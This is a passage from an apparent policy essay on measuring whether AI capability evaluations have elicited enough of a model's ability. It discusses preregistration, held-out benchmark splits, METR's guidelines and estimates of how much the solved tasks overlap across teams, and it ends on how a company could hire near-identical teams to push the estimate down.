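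In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. In it, the network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and treats preregistration (agreeing on the research plan before collecting data) as best practice. The preregistered plan would be a good place to write down the stopping rule.

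The guide also recommends tuning prompts on one part of a benchmark and reporting results on the rest, typically 20% to 30% of the tasks. This prevents teams from fitting their methods to the test, but it makes the solve table much smaller. With 25 of the example's 100 tasks, f1 would be about 3 and f2 about 1, too few for a useful estimate. To use the overlap, an evaluator would need a much longer task list or a separate set of tasks for tuning.

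None of these documents sets a numerical test for sufficient elicitation. In the older guidelines that come closest, METR (2024) asks evaluators to declare that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their score, and suggests that another team should ideally try. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

The next-team forecast is relevant to that declaration, but the two measure different things. In the invented example, each of the five teams solves about 36 tasks, and a sixth would too. Each team could honestly declare that another team like it wouldn't beat its own score by much, even though the five together had already solved 56 tasks. To judge what the model can do, it would be better to estimate how many tasks another team would add to the union.

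Overlap estimates could also help meet the code's requirement to match likely misusers, because each estimate describes a particular pool of teams. An evaluator could recruit teams with roughly the skills and resources of those misusers. AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in expertise and access to computing power, so one table might not represent all of them.

A high estimate would then give a regulator good reason to ask for more elicitation. It could also help set a safety margin, which METR (2025) includes in its sample safety framework for AI companies. In the example, the margin should allow for at least 14 solvable tasks beyond the 56 that the teams solved.

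A low estimate would be weaker evidence, especially if the company chose the teams. Briand and colleagues mention a similar problem with pass marks for inspections, which can tempt inspectors to find just enough faults to pass. A company that needed a low estimate could hire five teams with nearly identical methods. The teams would solve mostly the same tasks, which would lower the estimate without improving elicitation. If regulators accept overlap as evidence, someone other than the company should choose the teams.
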